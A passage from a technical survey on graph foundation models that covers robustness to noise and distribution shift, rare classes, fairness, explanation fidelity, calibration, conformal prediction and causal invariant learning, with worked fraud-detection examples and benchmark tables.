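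The most informative test would give a current language model the labelled nodes of hm-categories, a programming environment and as much computing time as Platonov and colleagues allowed for tuning GNNs, then compare its score with GraphPFN's 78.7 per cent. There would be less reason to pre-train special models for graphs if the language model could match that score by building its own predictor. If it could do so only by downloading GraphPFN, it would still depend on such a model.

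## Testing reliability under noise, distribution shift and rare classes

Most accuracy tests use training and test nodes drawn at random from one graph. The data people later use a model on is rarely so similar to its training data, and this difference is called a distribution shift. A fraud model, for example, has to classify accounts opened after it was trained, handle records with missing links, and detect a class that may make up one account in a hundred.

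### Four sources of distribution shift

Li and colleagues define shift in terms of environments. An environment $e$ is a set of conditions that produces graphs $G$ and labels $Y$ with probability $p_e(G, Y)$. The training data are a mixture of several environments:

$$p_{\text{src}}(G, Y) = \sum_{e} \pi_e\, p_e(G, Y), \qquad \sum_e \pi_e = 1.$$

The data in use follow another distribution, $p_{\text{tgt}}$, and there is a shift whenever $p_{\text{src}} \neq p_{\text{tgt}}$. The user wants the predictor with the lowest loss on the target,

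$$f^* = \arg\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(G,Y) \sim p_{\text{tgt}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(G), Y)\big],$$

but developers can only minimise the loss on $p_{\text{src}}$.

A change in the weights $\pi_e$ alone can raise a model's average error. Suppose a model is wrong about 5 per cent of business accounts and 30 per cent of student accounts. If the training data are 90 per cent business accounts and 10 per cent student accounts, its average error is 7.5 per cent. At a bank where those proportions are reversed, its average error is 27.5 per cent.

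It also matters which part of the distribution changes. The inputs may change while their relation to the labels stays the same, as when a bank gains older customers. Unlabelled data are enough to detect this kind of change. But if fraudsters learn to imitate honest spending, the same behaviour no longer implies the same label, and detecting this change requires new labels.

Li and colleagues separate four sources of shift:

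- **Structure.** The edges or features follow a different pattern. A model trained on accounts with dozens of transfers has to judge new accounts with one or two. Researchers test this by rewiring edges or by moving to a graph with a different degree distribution.
- **Domain.** People collect or label the data differently. One bank may call an account fraudulent after a complaint and another only after a conviction. The usual test holds out a whole domain.
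- **Modality.** A kind of input is missing or worse than before. A shop may have product descriptions in one country and only photographs in another. Testers hide the text and measure the loss in accuracy.
- **Task.** The required output changes, for example from a product's category to its price. Testers use one model for several kinds of task without retraining it.

These sources often occur together. Moving from a citation network to a set of molecules can change all four, so a fall in accuracy alone is not enough to identify the cause. Li and colleagues conclude that no single test is sufficient. They also note that existing theoretical guarantees mostly assume training and test data come from the same distribution.

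### The GRL-Safety benchmark

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, compared twelve methods on 25 graphs in a benchmark called GRL-Safety. It has five parts, or axes: corrupted inputs, distribution shift, rare classes, fairness and explanations. The methods are:

- DeepWalk and Node2vec, which learn from random walks along the edges and ignore node features;
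- three ordinary GNNs: GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE;
- two self-supervised methods, BGRL and GraphMAE;
- five foundation models: GFT, GIT, UniGraph2, One for All and LLaGA.

All 25 graphs contain text, which the same language encoder turns into vectors of 768 numbers. The seven methods with a pre-training stage were all pre-trained on the same nine graphs. Guo and colleagues then adapted each method in its usual way, with five random seeds.

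Seven of the 25 test graphs were also in the pre-training collection. The team includes several developers of GFT and GIT.

### Noisy features and missing edges

In the first set of tests, the models trained on clean data and received damaged data afterwards. Guo and colleagues added random noise to the features,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sigma\, \mathbf{s} \odot \boldsymbol{\varepsilon},$$

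where $\mathbf{s}$ holds each feature's standard deviation in the training data and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is standard Gaussian noise. At the strongest setting, $\sigma = 2$, the noise is twice as large as the natural variation. In a separate test they deleted up to half of the edges at random. The table shows how many points of accuracy some of the methods lost at the strongest settings, averaged over four graphs.

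| Method | Noisy features | Half the edges deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| UniGraph2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| GIT | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| One for All | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| DeepWalk | not applicable | 9.6 |
| Node2vec | not applicable | 9.8 |

Among the foundation models, UniGraph2 handles missing edges better than noisy features, while Guo and colleagues found the reverse for LLaGA.

The large number of neighbours per node may help explain the GAT's small losses. In WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science, a node has 37 neighbours on average. Independent errors partly cancel when averaged, so a plain mean over 37 neighbours reduces the noise from 2 standard deviations to $2/\sqrt{37}$, or about 0.33. Deleting half the edges still leaves about 18 neighbours per node on average.

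Real errors are often correlated. If a supplier starts reporting prices in cents instead of dollars, every price from that supplier is wrong in the same way, and averaging over neighbours does not help. Good results with independent Gaussian noise are therefore weak evidence that a model will stay reliable when a data feed is faulty.

### New conditions: degree, time, molecules and entities

Guo and colleagues tested a shift in node degree by training on the 60 per cent of nodes with the most edges and testing on the 20 per cent with the fewest. GraphMAE had the smallest average drop, 6.75 points across six graphs. The size of the drop can depend as much on the graph as on the method. GFT lost 1.4 points on PubMed and 17.9 on the Arxiv citation network.

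The size of the drop is a poor guide to which model to use. On Amazon-Ratings, a graph of products, DeepWalk lost only 1.1 points, but its accuracy was already low. On poorly connected nodes it was 37.3 per cent, compared with 43.6 per cent for the GCN.

The same problem affects the test on new molecules. The next table gives the AUC on the BACE molecule dataset for a random split and for a scaffold split, which tests on molecules with new core structures.

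| Method | Random split | New scaffolds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 66.7 | 56.9 | 9.7 |
| UniGraph2 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 11.7 |
| GCN | 64.5 | 52.1 | 12.3 |
| One for All | 84.0 | 66.6 | 17.3 |
| GIT | 82.8 | 65.2 | 17.5 |
| BGRL | 85.3 | 61.7 | 23.6 |

One for All scores almost ten points higher than GraphSAGE on new scaffolds, so it would be the better choice for a chemist screening them, although Guo and colleagues highlight GraphSAGE for its small drop in score. On Tox21, another molecular dataset, UniGraph2 has the smallest drop of the ten methods tested (5.4 points) but also the lowest score on new scaffolds.

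Guo and colleagues tested a shift in time by training the models on Arxiv papers from 2010 or earlier and having them classify papers from 2017 or later. Even One for All, which had the smallest drop, lost 9.61 points. This may understate the effect of the shift, because One for All may have been pre-trained on the later papers' labels. It normally uses labels in pre-training, Arxiv was in the pre-training collection, and Guo and colleagues do not mention removing the later papers.

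No model scored best on both knowledge graphs when tested on new entities. BGRL had the best mean reciprocal rank on WN18RR, at 0.231, but scored 0.088 on FB15K237. One for All had the best score on FB15K237, at 0.186, but scored 0.075 on WN18RR. Both graphs were in the pre-training collection, so the test entities were new only to the later training stage. The benchmark does not include ULTRA, which Galkin and colleagues designed to handle new entities.

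### How good accuracy can hide a missed class

Suppose 20 of a bank's 1,000 accounts are fraudulent. Recall is the share of a class that a model correctly identifies, and balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for fraudulent and honest accounts.

| Method | Frauds found | Honest accounts flagged | Accuracy | Recall on fraud | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
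| Model A | 2 | 5 | 97.7% | 10% | 54.7% |
| Model B | 16 | 60 | 93.6% | 80% | 86.9% |

Model A has higher accuracy but misses 18 of the 20 frauds. If a missed fraud costs $500 and checking a flagged account costs $5, model A costs the bank $9,035 and model B $2,380.

Guo and colleagues created rare classes by removing training labels. In each graph, they treated the half of the classes with the fewest labels as minor and cut each one to a fifth, a tenth or a twentieth of the size of the largest class. They left the test set unchanged. The clearest failure was LLaGA's on DBLP, an academic graph with four classes. At the one-twentieth ratio, it correctly classified 86.7 per cent of nodes in the major classes and none in the minor ones.

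At a ratio of ten, a different method had the highest minor-class recall on each of four graphs:

- LLaGA on Cora, with 54.1 per cent
- GAT on CiteSeer, with 34.2 per cent
- GraphMAE on WikiCS, with 67.9 per cent
- UniGraph2 on Elec-Computers, a graph of products, with 58.7 per cent

Success on one citation network did not carry over to another, since LLaGA found only 10.8 per cent of the minor-class papers in CiteSeer.

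Some of these differences may reflect how readily a model predicts a rare class rather than how well it recognises one. On PubMed, at a ratio of 20, UniGraph2 found 49.5 per cent of the minor class and 80.0 per cent of the major ones, while GraphSAGE found 10.1 and 99.4 per cent. A developer can often make a similar trade-off by giving rare classes more weight in the loss or lowering the threshold for predicting them. Guo and colleagues used no reweighting or oversampling, so their results show how the methods perform without these common remedies.

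The test also combines rarity with a severe shortage of labels. If the largest class has 20 labelled nodes, as in the standard split of Cora, a minor class has two at an imbalance ratio of ten and one at a ratio of 20. The minor classes remain as common as before in the test set, but real fraud is also rare when a model is in use, so false alarms are a bigger problem. With 100 frauds among 100,000 transfers, a model that finds 80 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest transfers produces 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

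### Poorly connected nodes and demographic groups

A model can also be less accurate for some groups of nodes than for others. Guo and colleagues compared accuracy on the 20% of test nodes with the most edges and the 20% with the fewest. GFT was more accurate on the well-connected nodes, by 14.58 points in WikiCS and 3.62 points in ElePhoto, a graph of photography products. Some gap is to be expected, because message passing gathers less information for nodes with few neighbours.

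A gap in accuracy between well-connected and poorly connected nodes can also come from how the labels are distributed. In Tolokers, a graph of crowdsourcing workers, GFT and GraphMAE each classified 72.13 per cent of well-connected workers and 83.49 per cent of poorly connected ones correctly, with almost no variation between runs. Two different methods probably wouldn't match so closely unless both predicted "not banned" for almost every worker. The 11.4-point gap would then mean only that bans are more common among well-connected workers.

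Tolokers also supplies the benchmark's one demographic test, which compares workers with and without higher education. Writing $s$ for the education group, $y = 1$ for a banned worker and $\hat{y} = 1$ for a worker the model flags, two of the measures are

$$\Delta_{\text{flag}} = |P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 0) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 1)|,$$

$$\Delta_{\text{recall}} = |P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 0, y = 1) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 1, y = 1)|.$$

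| Method | AUC | Gap in flag rate | Gap in recall | Gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMAE | 68.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 11.7 |
| GFT | 72.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| GIT | 76.7 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| BGRL | 80.4 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 8.3 |

GraphMAE and GFT have the smallest gaps in the two middle columns, but a model that flags nobody would have no gap in either. Their AUC gaps, which do not depend on a threshold, are larger than BGRL's. Fairness scores therefore need to appear next to a measure of usefulness.

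One attribute on one graph is very little evidence, and there seems to be hardly any other published work on demographic fairness in graph foundation models. Research on ordinary GNNs is further along, and *Grad2Fair* (2026) cites several studies that found biased predictions against groups defined by attributes such as gender and race. Many remedies require data on each person's group, which privacy rules may prevent people from using, so *Grad2Fair* tries to derive a substitute from the network's gradients. Adapting a pre-trained model adds another difficulty, because the bias may come from pre-training graphs that the person adapting it has never seen.

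### Do the highlighted edges matter?

Some tools explain a prediction by highlighting the edges that influenced it most. Guo and colleagues tested such explanations with gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in a node's features would change the prediction. An edge's score is the sum of the gradient sizes at its two ends. They took the top 10 per cent of edges within two steps of each test node and made two measurements:

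$$\text{Fid}^{+} = p_0 - p_{\text{without top edges}}, \qquad \text{Fid}^{-} = p_0 - p_{\text{only top edges}}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the original probability of the predicted class. Removing the important edges should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only those edges should preserve it. The combined score is the harmonic mean of $\text{Fid}^{+}$ and $1 - \text{Fid}^{-}$.

For example, suppose the probability is 0.9 with all edges, 0.5 without the highlighted edges and 0.8 with only the highlighted edges. Then $\text{Fid}^{+}$ is 0.4, $\text{Fid}^{-}$ is 0.1 and the combined score is 0.55. If randomly chosen edges score 0.09, the explanation has a lift of 0.46, or 46 on the benchmark's scale.

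GFT had the highest average lift across eight graphs (31.30), followed by GraphSAGE (27.23) and GIT (24.26). The other five methods averaged 14 or less. One for All and LLaGA could not be included because their designs do not give comparable gradients for edges.

GFT's lead did not extend to molecules, where Guo and colleagues removed atoms instead of edges. On Tox21, the GCN scored 59.9 and GFT 45.4. On ChemHIV, BGRL led with 33.9, while GFT scored 16.1 and the GCN 2.6.

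A high lift has a drawback, because predictions that depend heavily on a few edges may fail if those edges are wrong or missing. On WikiCS, removing the top tenth of nearby edges lowered GFT's confidence by 58 points on average, which suggests this kind of dependence. Some of that drop may come from the test itself, since a graph without its key edges can look unlike anything in the training data. An explanation can also faithfully identify an edge that the model should not have relied on, such as one that reflects a spurious correlation.

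### Do foundation models have an advantage?

Guo and colleagues conclude that foundation models are strong in particular aspects of reliability but have no general advantage. On Elec-Computers, for example, One for All had the smallest accuracy gap between well-connected and poorly connected nodes, and its accuracy on poorly connected nodes was 73.3 per cent, compared with 66.5 for the GCN. But in the test of rare classes on the same dataset, at a ratio of ten, it found only 29.2 per cent of minor-class products, the lowest figure of all twelve methods. Either test alone would have given a misleading picture of the model.

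The conclusion holds for the five foundation models in GRL-Safety but may not hold for others. The benchmark includes no model based on prior-data fitted networks, so it provides no evidence about GraphPFN or G2T-FM. Every graph in it contains text, so it also provides little evidence about tables of prices and counts. It does not test privacy, adaptive attacks or calibration.

### Calibration

A fraud team that sends uncertain cases to a human needs to know whether it can trust the model's confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition of a calibrated classifier:

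$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p.$$

In words, of all the predictions with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

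Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95 per cent confidence and gets 51 right, then makes 40 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 85 per cent in the first bin, 10 percentage points below its confidence, and 60 per cent in the second, equal to its confidence. The first bin holds 60 per cent of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.06$.

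A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. If 2 per cent of accounts are fraudulent, a model that gives every account a fraud probability of 2 per cent is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish fraudulent accounts from legitimate ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), depends on both calibration and how well the model separates the classes. *HardwareDx* (2026), which presents a graph foundation model for data-centre repairs, reports both measures.

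Ordinary GNNs can be overconfident or underconfident. The review of connectome-based learning describes overconfidence as pervasive in deep graph networks, while *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) addresses underconfidence. *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (2025) reports that calibration varies with a node's degree, class and location, and that standard corrections sometimes raised the confidence of groups that were already overconfident.

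Prior-data fitted networks such as TabPFN learn to approximate exact probabilities for synthetic data. *Can TabPFN Compete with GNNs for Node Classification via Graph Tabularization?* (2025) describes TabPFN's class probabilities as calibrated, but their calibration on real graphs has to be measured.

*Valid for Free* (Nguyen, Phung and colleagues, 2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of TabICL, a table model that received each node's features and neighbourhood averages as a row. TabICL's ECE averaged 0.019 over ten graphs. A GCN averaged 0.029, even after temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number fitted on held-out labels. TabICL had the lower error on nine graphs, but on three of those the difference was smaller than the GCN's variation between runs.

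These results are encouraging, but half the nodes in each graph had labels. Research on medical tables suggests more caution. In simulations where the true risks were known, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) found that even 3,000 patients did not guarantee good calibration for any model. After recalibration on 500 local patients, every foundation model matched a corrected logistic regression that had been recalibrated the same way.

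Nguyen and colleagues did not test GraphPFN. They cite only one other calibration test of table models on graphs, a small experiment on two datasets in *LoGIC*.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible classes that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. A simple version has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled nodes that played no part in training or in the model's context.
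2. Give each node a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to its true class.
3. Sort the scores and take the $j$-th smallest as the threshold, where $j = \lceil 0.9\,(n + 1) \rceil$.
4. For a new node, include every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 nodes set aside, $j$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A node with probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 gets the first two classes.

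The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although a poor model produces larger sets. If the new node and the 99 others are random picks from the same population, the new node's true-class score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90 per cent of the time. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) explains that this argument needs only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the examples does not affect their joint probability. This is a weaker condition than independence, so the method can work on linked nodes.

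Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that prediction sets built with TabICL had close to 90 per cent coverage on all ten graphs. The sets contained an average of 1.4 classes for Cora and 3.4 for Actor, a heterophilous graph. The researchers report that earlier work on table models for graphs had not measured coverage.

Coverage was below average for nodes that share a label with fewer than a fifth of their neighbours, at 82 per cent on Minesweeper, an artificial graph based on the game, and 75 per cent on Tolokers. A fraudster connected mostly to honest accounts is an example of such a node.

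A common refinement makes this worse on some graphs. It averages each node's scores with its neighbours' scores, which tends to shrink the sets on homophilous graphs. If a program decides whether to do this from the raw homophily ratio $h$, imbalanced classes can mislead it. Nguyen and colleagues use an adjusted ratio instead,

$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h - P}{1 - P},$$

where $P$ is the ratio to expect if edges ignored the labels. When 5 per cent of accounts are fraudulent and edges fall at random, $h$ and $P$ are both about 0.905, so the adjusted ratio is zero. Tolokers has a raw ratio of 0.59 and an adjusted one of 0.10. Using the raw ratio lowered coverage among low-homophily nodes by 12 points on Tolokers and 27 on Minesweeper, while overall coverage stayed at 90 per cent.

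The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. If a bank sets the threshold with last year's accounts and applies it to this year's, the two sets of accounts are no longer random samples from one population. A prediction set also cannot include a class that nobody has labelled yet. *GLIP-OOD* (2025) uses a graph foundation model to detect nodes from unknown classes without any labelled nodes.

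### A test plan

Testing everything is rarely practical, so testing should start with the failures that would do the most harm. The baselines should go through the same tests as the foundation model.

| Expected failure | What to do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or missing records | Damage the data as your own systems do: delete recent edges, empty a column, change a unit | Accuracy at several levels of damage |
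| Change over time | Train up to one date and test on a later period | The score in each later month, as well as the drop |
| New customers or products | Test nodes with no more than two edges separately | Accuracy by number of edges |
| A new branch or country | Hold out one whole branch | The score there with zero, ten and 100 local labels |
| Missing text or images | Hide them at test time | Accuracy with and without them |
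| A rare class | Keep the real class proportions in the test set | Recall, false alarms and total cost at the chosen threshold |
| Unequal treatment | Compare groups, and include a model that flags nobody | Recall, false alarms and AUC for each group |
| Misplaced confidence | Recalibrate on recent local labels, then test on later data | ECE, Brier score, and coverage for low-homophily nodes |
| An unknown class | Remove one class from the labels and leave its nodes in the test set | How often the model is confidently wrong about them |
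| Misleading explanations | Remove the highlighted edges, then the same number of random ones | The difference in the model's confidence |

If the pre-training data included the test graph's later records, the tests on new periods and new entities will flatter the model.

Rare classes need larger test sets than most people expect. The standard error of a recall $r$ measured on $n$ examples of the class is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. With 20 frauds and a recall of 80 per cent, the standard error is about nine percentage points, which is too large to tell two similar models apart. With 256 frauds, it falls to 2.5 points. A small bank may have to combine several months of data to collect that many.

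Running the time test twice on an in-context model, once with old labelled examples and once with recent ones, shows whether recent examples restore its accuracy. If they do, updating the examples regularly may be enough. If they don't, the model needs to be fine-tuned on recent data or replaced, and the old system should keep running until the new one passes the same test.

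## Checking whether predictions rest on causes

Testing a fraud model on data from a later month or a new branch can show that its accuracy has fallen, but not which of the patterns it relies on will fail next. Some researchers therefore want models to rely on causes, which should remain predictive when conditions change.

### An invented example

Suppose a bank has labelled accounts in two source graphs of equal size and wants to use a model on a third graph. Half the accounts in each graph are fraudulent. A high degree (many edges) and a device shared with another account are both warning signs. The table gives the accuracy of each sign in per cent. All the numbers are invented.

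| Warning sign | Source 1 | Source 2 | Sources pooled | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High degree | 90 | 80 | 85 | 20 |
| Shared device | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the pooled data, so it selects degree. Giving the model both signs does not help if their errors are independent, because degree is the stronger evidence whenever they disagree, and the model's predictions are the same as with degree alone. The correlation between degree and fraud is spurious, and accuracy falls to 20 per cent in the target graph, where fraudsters have perhaps learned to keep few contacts.

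A shared device is a stable sign of fraud, but it may not be a cause. One criminal may run dozens of fake accounts from a single phone, so the sharing is a result of the fraud. Banning shared phones might then only make criminals buy more phones.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Another invented case shows why the difference matters. A bank has 1,000 customers, of whom 200 are easy targets for scams. It phones 160 of these and 80 of the other 800 to warn them. The share of customers who then lose money is:

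| | Phoned | Not phoned |
|---|---|---|
| Easy targets | 30% | 50% |
| Other customers | 2.5% | 5% |
| All customers | 20.8% | 7.4% |

The bottom row shows the observational probability $P(Y \mid T)$ that a customer loses money ($Y$) given that the bank phoned ($T$). Phoned customers lose money more often because the bank mostly phones easy targets.

The second question is about an intervention: what would happen if the bank phoned everybody? The notation is $P(Y \mid do(T))$, where $do$ means that somebody sets $T$ by decision, whatever would normally determine it. If $Z$, being an easy target, is the only thing that affects both calls and losses, then

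$$P(Y \mid do(T = t)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid T = t, Z = z)\, P(Z = z).$$

This gives $0.2 \times 30 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = 8$ per cent if the bank phones everybody and 14 per cent if it phones nobody. Calls prevent losses, although the raw comparison suggests the opposite. $Z$ is called a confounder, and the bank could not make this correction without a record of it.

A counterfactual question is about one customer whose outcome is already known. For example, the bank phoned Ada and she lost no money, but would she have lost money without the call? Even a perfect randomised experiment cannot answer this. It would show only that 14 per cent of customers lose money without a call and 8 per cent lose money with one. The same rates would result if calls saved 6 per cent of customers and harmed nobody, or if they saved 14 per cent and caused a different 8 per cent to lose money, for example by making them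 overconfident.

Graph foundation models learn to answer the first kind of question, because predicting hidden edges, features or labels teaches them what usually goes together in undisturbed data. That is enough for a bank choosing only which accounts to review, as long as the patterns last, but a bank deciding whom to phone needs an answer to the second kind of question.

### Invariant learning

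Invariant learning looks for patterns that stay the same across environments, such as the two source graphs. Its best-known form is invariant risk minimisation (IRM). *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) describes it as the search for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. In symbols,

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

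where $\Phi$ computes the representation, $w$ is the classifier and $R_e$ is the loss in environment $e$.

If $\Phi$ keeps only degree, the best classifier for source 1 gives a high-degree account a 90 per cent probability of fraud, and the best one for source 2 gives it 80 per cent. No single classifier is optimal in both sources, so degree fails the condition. If $\Phi$ keeps only shared devices, the best classifier gives an account that shares devices a 75 per cent probability in both sources, so shared devices meet the condition.

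The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so developers usually add a penalty to the loss. One version, VREx, penalises the variance of the loss between environments:

$$\text{mean}_e(R_e) + \lambda\, \text{Var}_e(R_e).$$

If the loss is the error rate, degree scores $0.15 + 0.0025\lambda$ and shared devices score 0.25. The method therefore chooses shared devices only if $\lambda$ is above 40, and the developer cannot learn from the two source graphs that $\lambda$ should be that high.

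Another approach minimises the loss in the worst environment. *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2024) states the goal of invariant graph learning this way. On the two sources, this approach would select degree, whose worst accuracy there is 80 per cent. It would select shared devices only if the environments included one like the target.

### Causal subgraphs

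On graphs, the stable part is usually taken to be a subgraph. A molecule might be toxic because of one reactive group, while the rest of its skeleton merely tends to accompany that group in the training data. Causal-subgraph methods split each graph $G$ into an invariant part $G_c$ and a variant part $G_s$, and assume that

$$Y = f(G_c), \qquad Y \perp G_s \mid G_c.$$

In words, the invariant part determines the label, and once it is known the rest of the graph adds nothing.

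GOODFormer, which Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Invariant Graph Transformer for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, learns the split with attention:

1. It gives each pair of nodes a score. Edges with high scores count mainly towards the invariant part, and the others count mainly towards the variant part.
2. One classifier makes a prediction from each part. During training, the variant part's output rescales the invariant part's prediction, which is meant to imitate setting the variant part by hand.
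3. The loss is the average over these imitated interventions plus $\lambda$ times the variance between them.
4. At test time, only the invariant part's prediction counts.

Liao and colleagues tested the model on shifted data. The next table gives accuracy for Motif, SST2 and Twitter, and AUC for the molecular datasets HIV and DrugOOD. Motif is an artificial dataset in which each graph combines a small pattern that determines the label with a larger base graph.

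| Test | Plain GNN | GNN with IRM | Best ordinary graph transformer | GOODFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, new base graphs | 63.8 | 59.9 | 46.5 | 82.0 |
| Motif, new sizes | 53.5 | 53.7 | 65.6 | 80.0 |
| HIV, new scaffolds | 69.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| HIV, new sizes | 59.2 | 59.9 | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| SST2, new sentence lengths | 80.5 | 80.8 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| Twitter, new sentence lengths | 55.1 | 55.5 | 58.9 | 59.4 |
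| DrugOOD, new assays | 71.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.8 |

The gains on Motif are large, though the first score has a standard deviation of 17 points over three runs. On the five real tests, GOODFormer leads the best ordinary transformer by one point or less, so most of its advantage over a plain GNN there could come from the transformer architecture. IRM adds less than a point on six tests and lowers the score by four on the other. GOODFormer works well when the data are built to contain an invariant subgraph, but there is little sign that it can find one in real molecules and sentences. Even on Motif, about three of the ten edges it ranks highest lie outside the true pattern.

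The assumptions behind these methods may be wrong. *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* argues that a graph can have several invariant subgraphs, while most methods extract only one. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning*, allow the causal subgraph to change over time and the label to contain random noise. Their model, DyCIL, keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring edges. It also corrects for the environment with a formula like the one for phone calls. Because the environment is unobserved, DyCIL has to infer it from the discarded edges, and the correction can be only as good as that inference.

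### Invariance in cross-domain pre-training

Li and colleagues list GOODFormer among graph foundation models, but Liao and colleagues train it separately on each dataset rather than pre-training it across domains.

IRM is hard to apply across domains because it compares how features relate to the same label in each environment, and a research topic in Cora has no counterpart among the labels in Tolokers, which mark banned workers. Developers of cross-domain models therefore use "invariance" in other senses. In MDGFM, it means that a graph and a refined copy of it get similar representations. GraphCLIP keeps the match between a graph and its text summary stable when the graph is slightly altered. Li and colleagues say that AutoGFM separates invariant patterns from variant ones. It uses the invariant patterns to choose a network architecture for each graph.

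None of these conditions tests whether a feature's relation to a label is stable. A node's degree would pass MDGFM's test if it remained after the refinement, even if it were an unreliable sign of fraud. The word has not been a guide to results either, since MDGFM did worse on hm-categories than always guessing the most common category.

### When the stable part cannot be identified

If predictions from degree had been 90 per cent accurate in both source graphs, degree would have looked as stable as shared devices and more accurate, so no method could have rejected it from those data alone.

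Two environments that differ may still be too few to expose unstable signs. Suppose that degree is 90 per cent accurate in source 1 and 60 per cent in source 2, while a second sign, the account's age, is 60 per cent accurate in source 1 and 90 per cent in source 2. Neither sign is stable, but if their errors are independent, then in each source 93 per cent of accounts with both signs are fraudulent, compared with 50 per cent of those with one and 7 per cent of those with neither. The number of signs an account has therefore meets the IRM condition exactly. Yet in a target where each sign is 20 per cent accurate, only 6 per cent of accounts with both are fraudulent. A third source graph would probably expose this combination, but each further unstable sign makes new combinations possible.

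Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2021. According to *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), they showed that IRM fails to recover the best invariant predictor when there are too few training environments. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues add that if all the environments share the same confounding, a method can learn a spurious correlation that is stable across them.

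Many graph datasets do not record which environment a graph came from. *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that infer the environments, and one method, GALA, with a proof that it can identify the invariant subgraph. Such proofs hold only under assumptions about how the graphs arose. For example, *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2022) proves that its method, CIGA, yields an invariant network if every environment follows the same assumed generation process. In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, CIGA scored slightly below a plain GNN on three of the five tests with real data.

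### When one node's treatment affects its neighbours

Most causal methods assume that treating one person affects nobody else. This is often false on a graph, since a customer who gets a call warning about scams may pass the warning on to friends. *Linear models for causal inference under network interference* (2026) calls this interference, or spillover. Without interference, each customer has two potential outcomes, one with a call and one without. If the outcome can also depend on who else gets a call, each customer in a network of $n$ has up to $2^n$ potential outcomes.

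Researchers make this manageable by assuming that only a summary matters, such as the share $e$ of a customer's contacts whom the bank phones. If $Y(t, e)$ is the outcome, the direct effect is $Y(1, e) - Y(0, e)$ and the spillover effect is $Y(t, e) - Y(t, 0)$.

Suppose that 14 per cent of customers lose money if nobody gets a call. A call lowers a customer's risk by 4 points, and calls to the customer's contacts lower it by up to 6 more, in proportion to $e$. The bank phones a random half of its customers. About half of each customer's contacts then get calls, so the risk is 7 per cent for customers who get a call and 11 per cent for those who don't. Comparing the two groups suggests that calls reduce risk by 4 points, but phoning everybody would reduce it by 10.

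A model with no input for the neighbours' treatment cannot estimate the missing 6 points. *Fill-Distance-Guided Active Learning for Causal Function Recovery under Network Interference* (2026) ran this comparison and found that leaving interference out fixes the estimated spillover at zero for every level of exposure. Message passing alone doesn't solve the problem, because a GNN can use neighbours' treatments as features and still learn only how they correlate with the outcome.

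An alternative is to assume that interference stays within separate groups, such as towns. The bank could then phone most people in some towns and few in others, and compare the towns.

### Homophily or influence

Linked people often behave alike, either because similar people form links (homophily) or because people copy their contacts (influence). Shalizi and Thomas argued in 2011 that the two are "generically confounded" in observational studies of social networks (cited in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, 2025).

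Two hypothetical worlds illustrate the difficulty. In the first, friends share a taste that the data do not record, and they never influence each other. In half of all pairs, both friends are bargain hunters, and each buys a certain product with probability 0.8. In the other half, neither is, and each buys it with probability 0.2. In the second world, taste plays no part. One friend decides first and buys the product with probability 0.5. The other then buys it with probability 0.68 if the first friend did and 0.32 if not.

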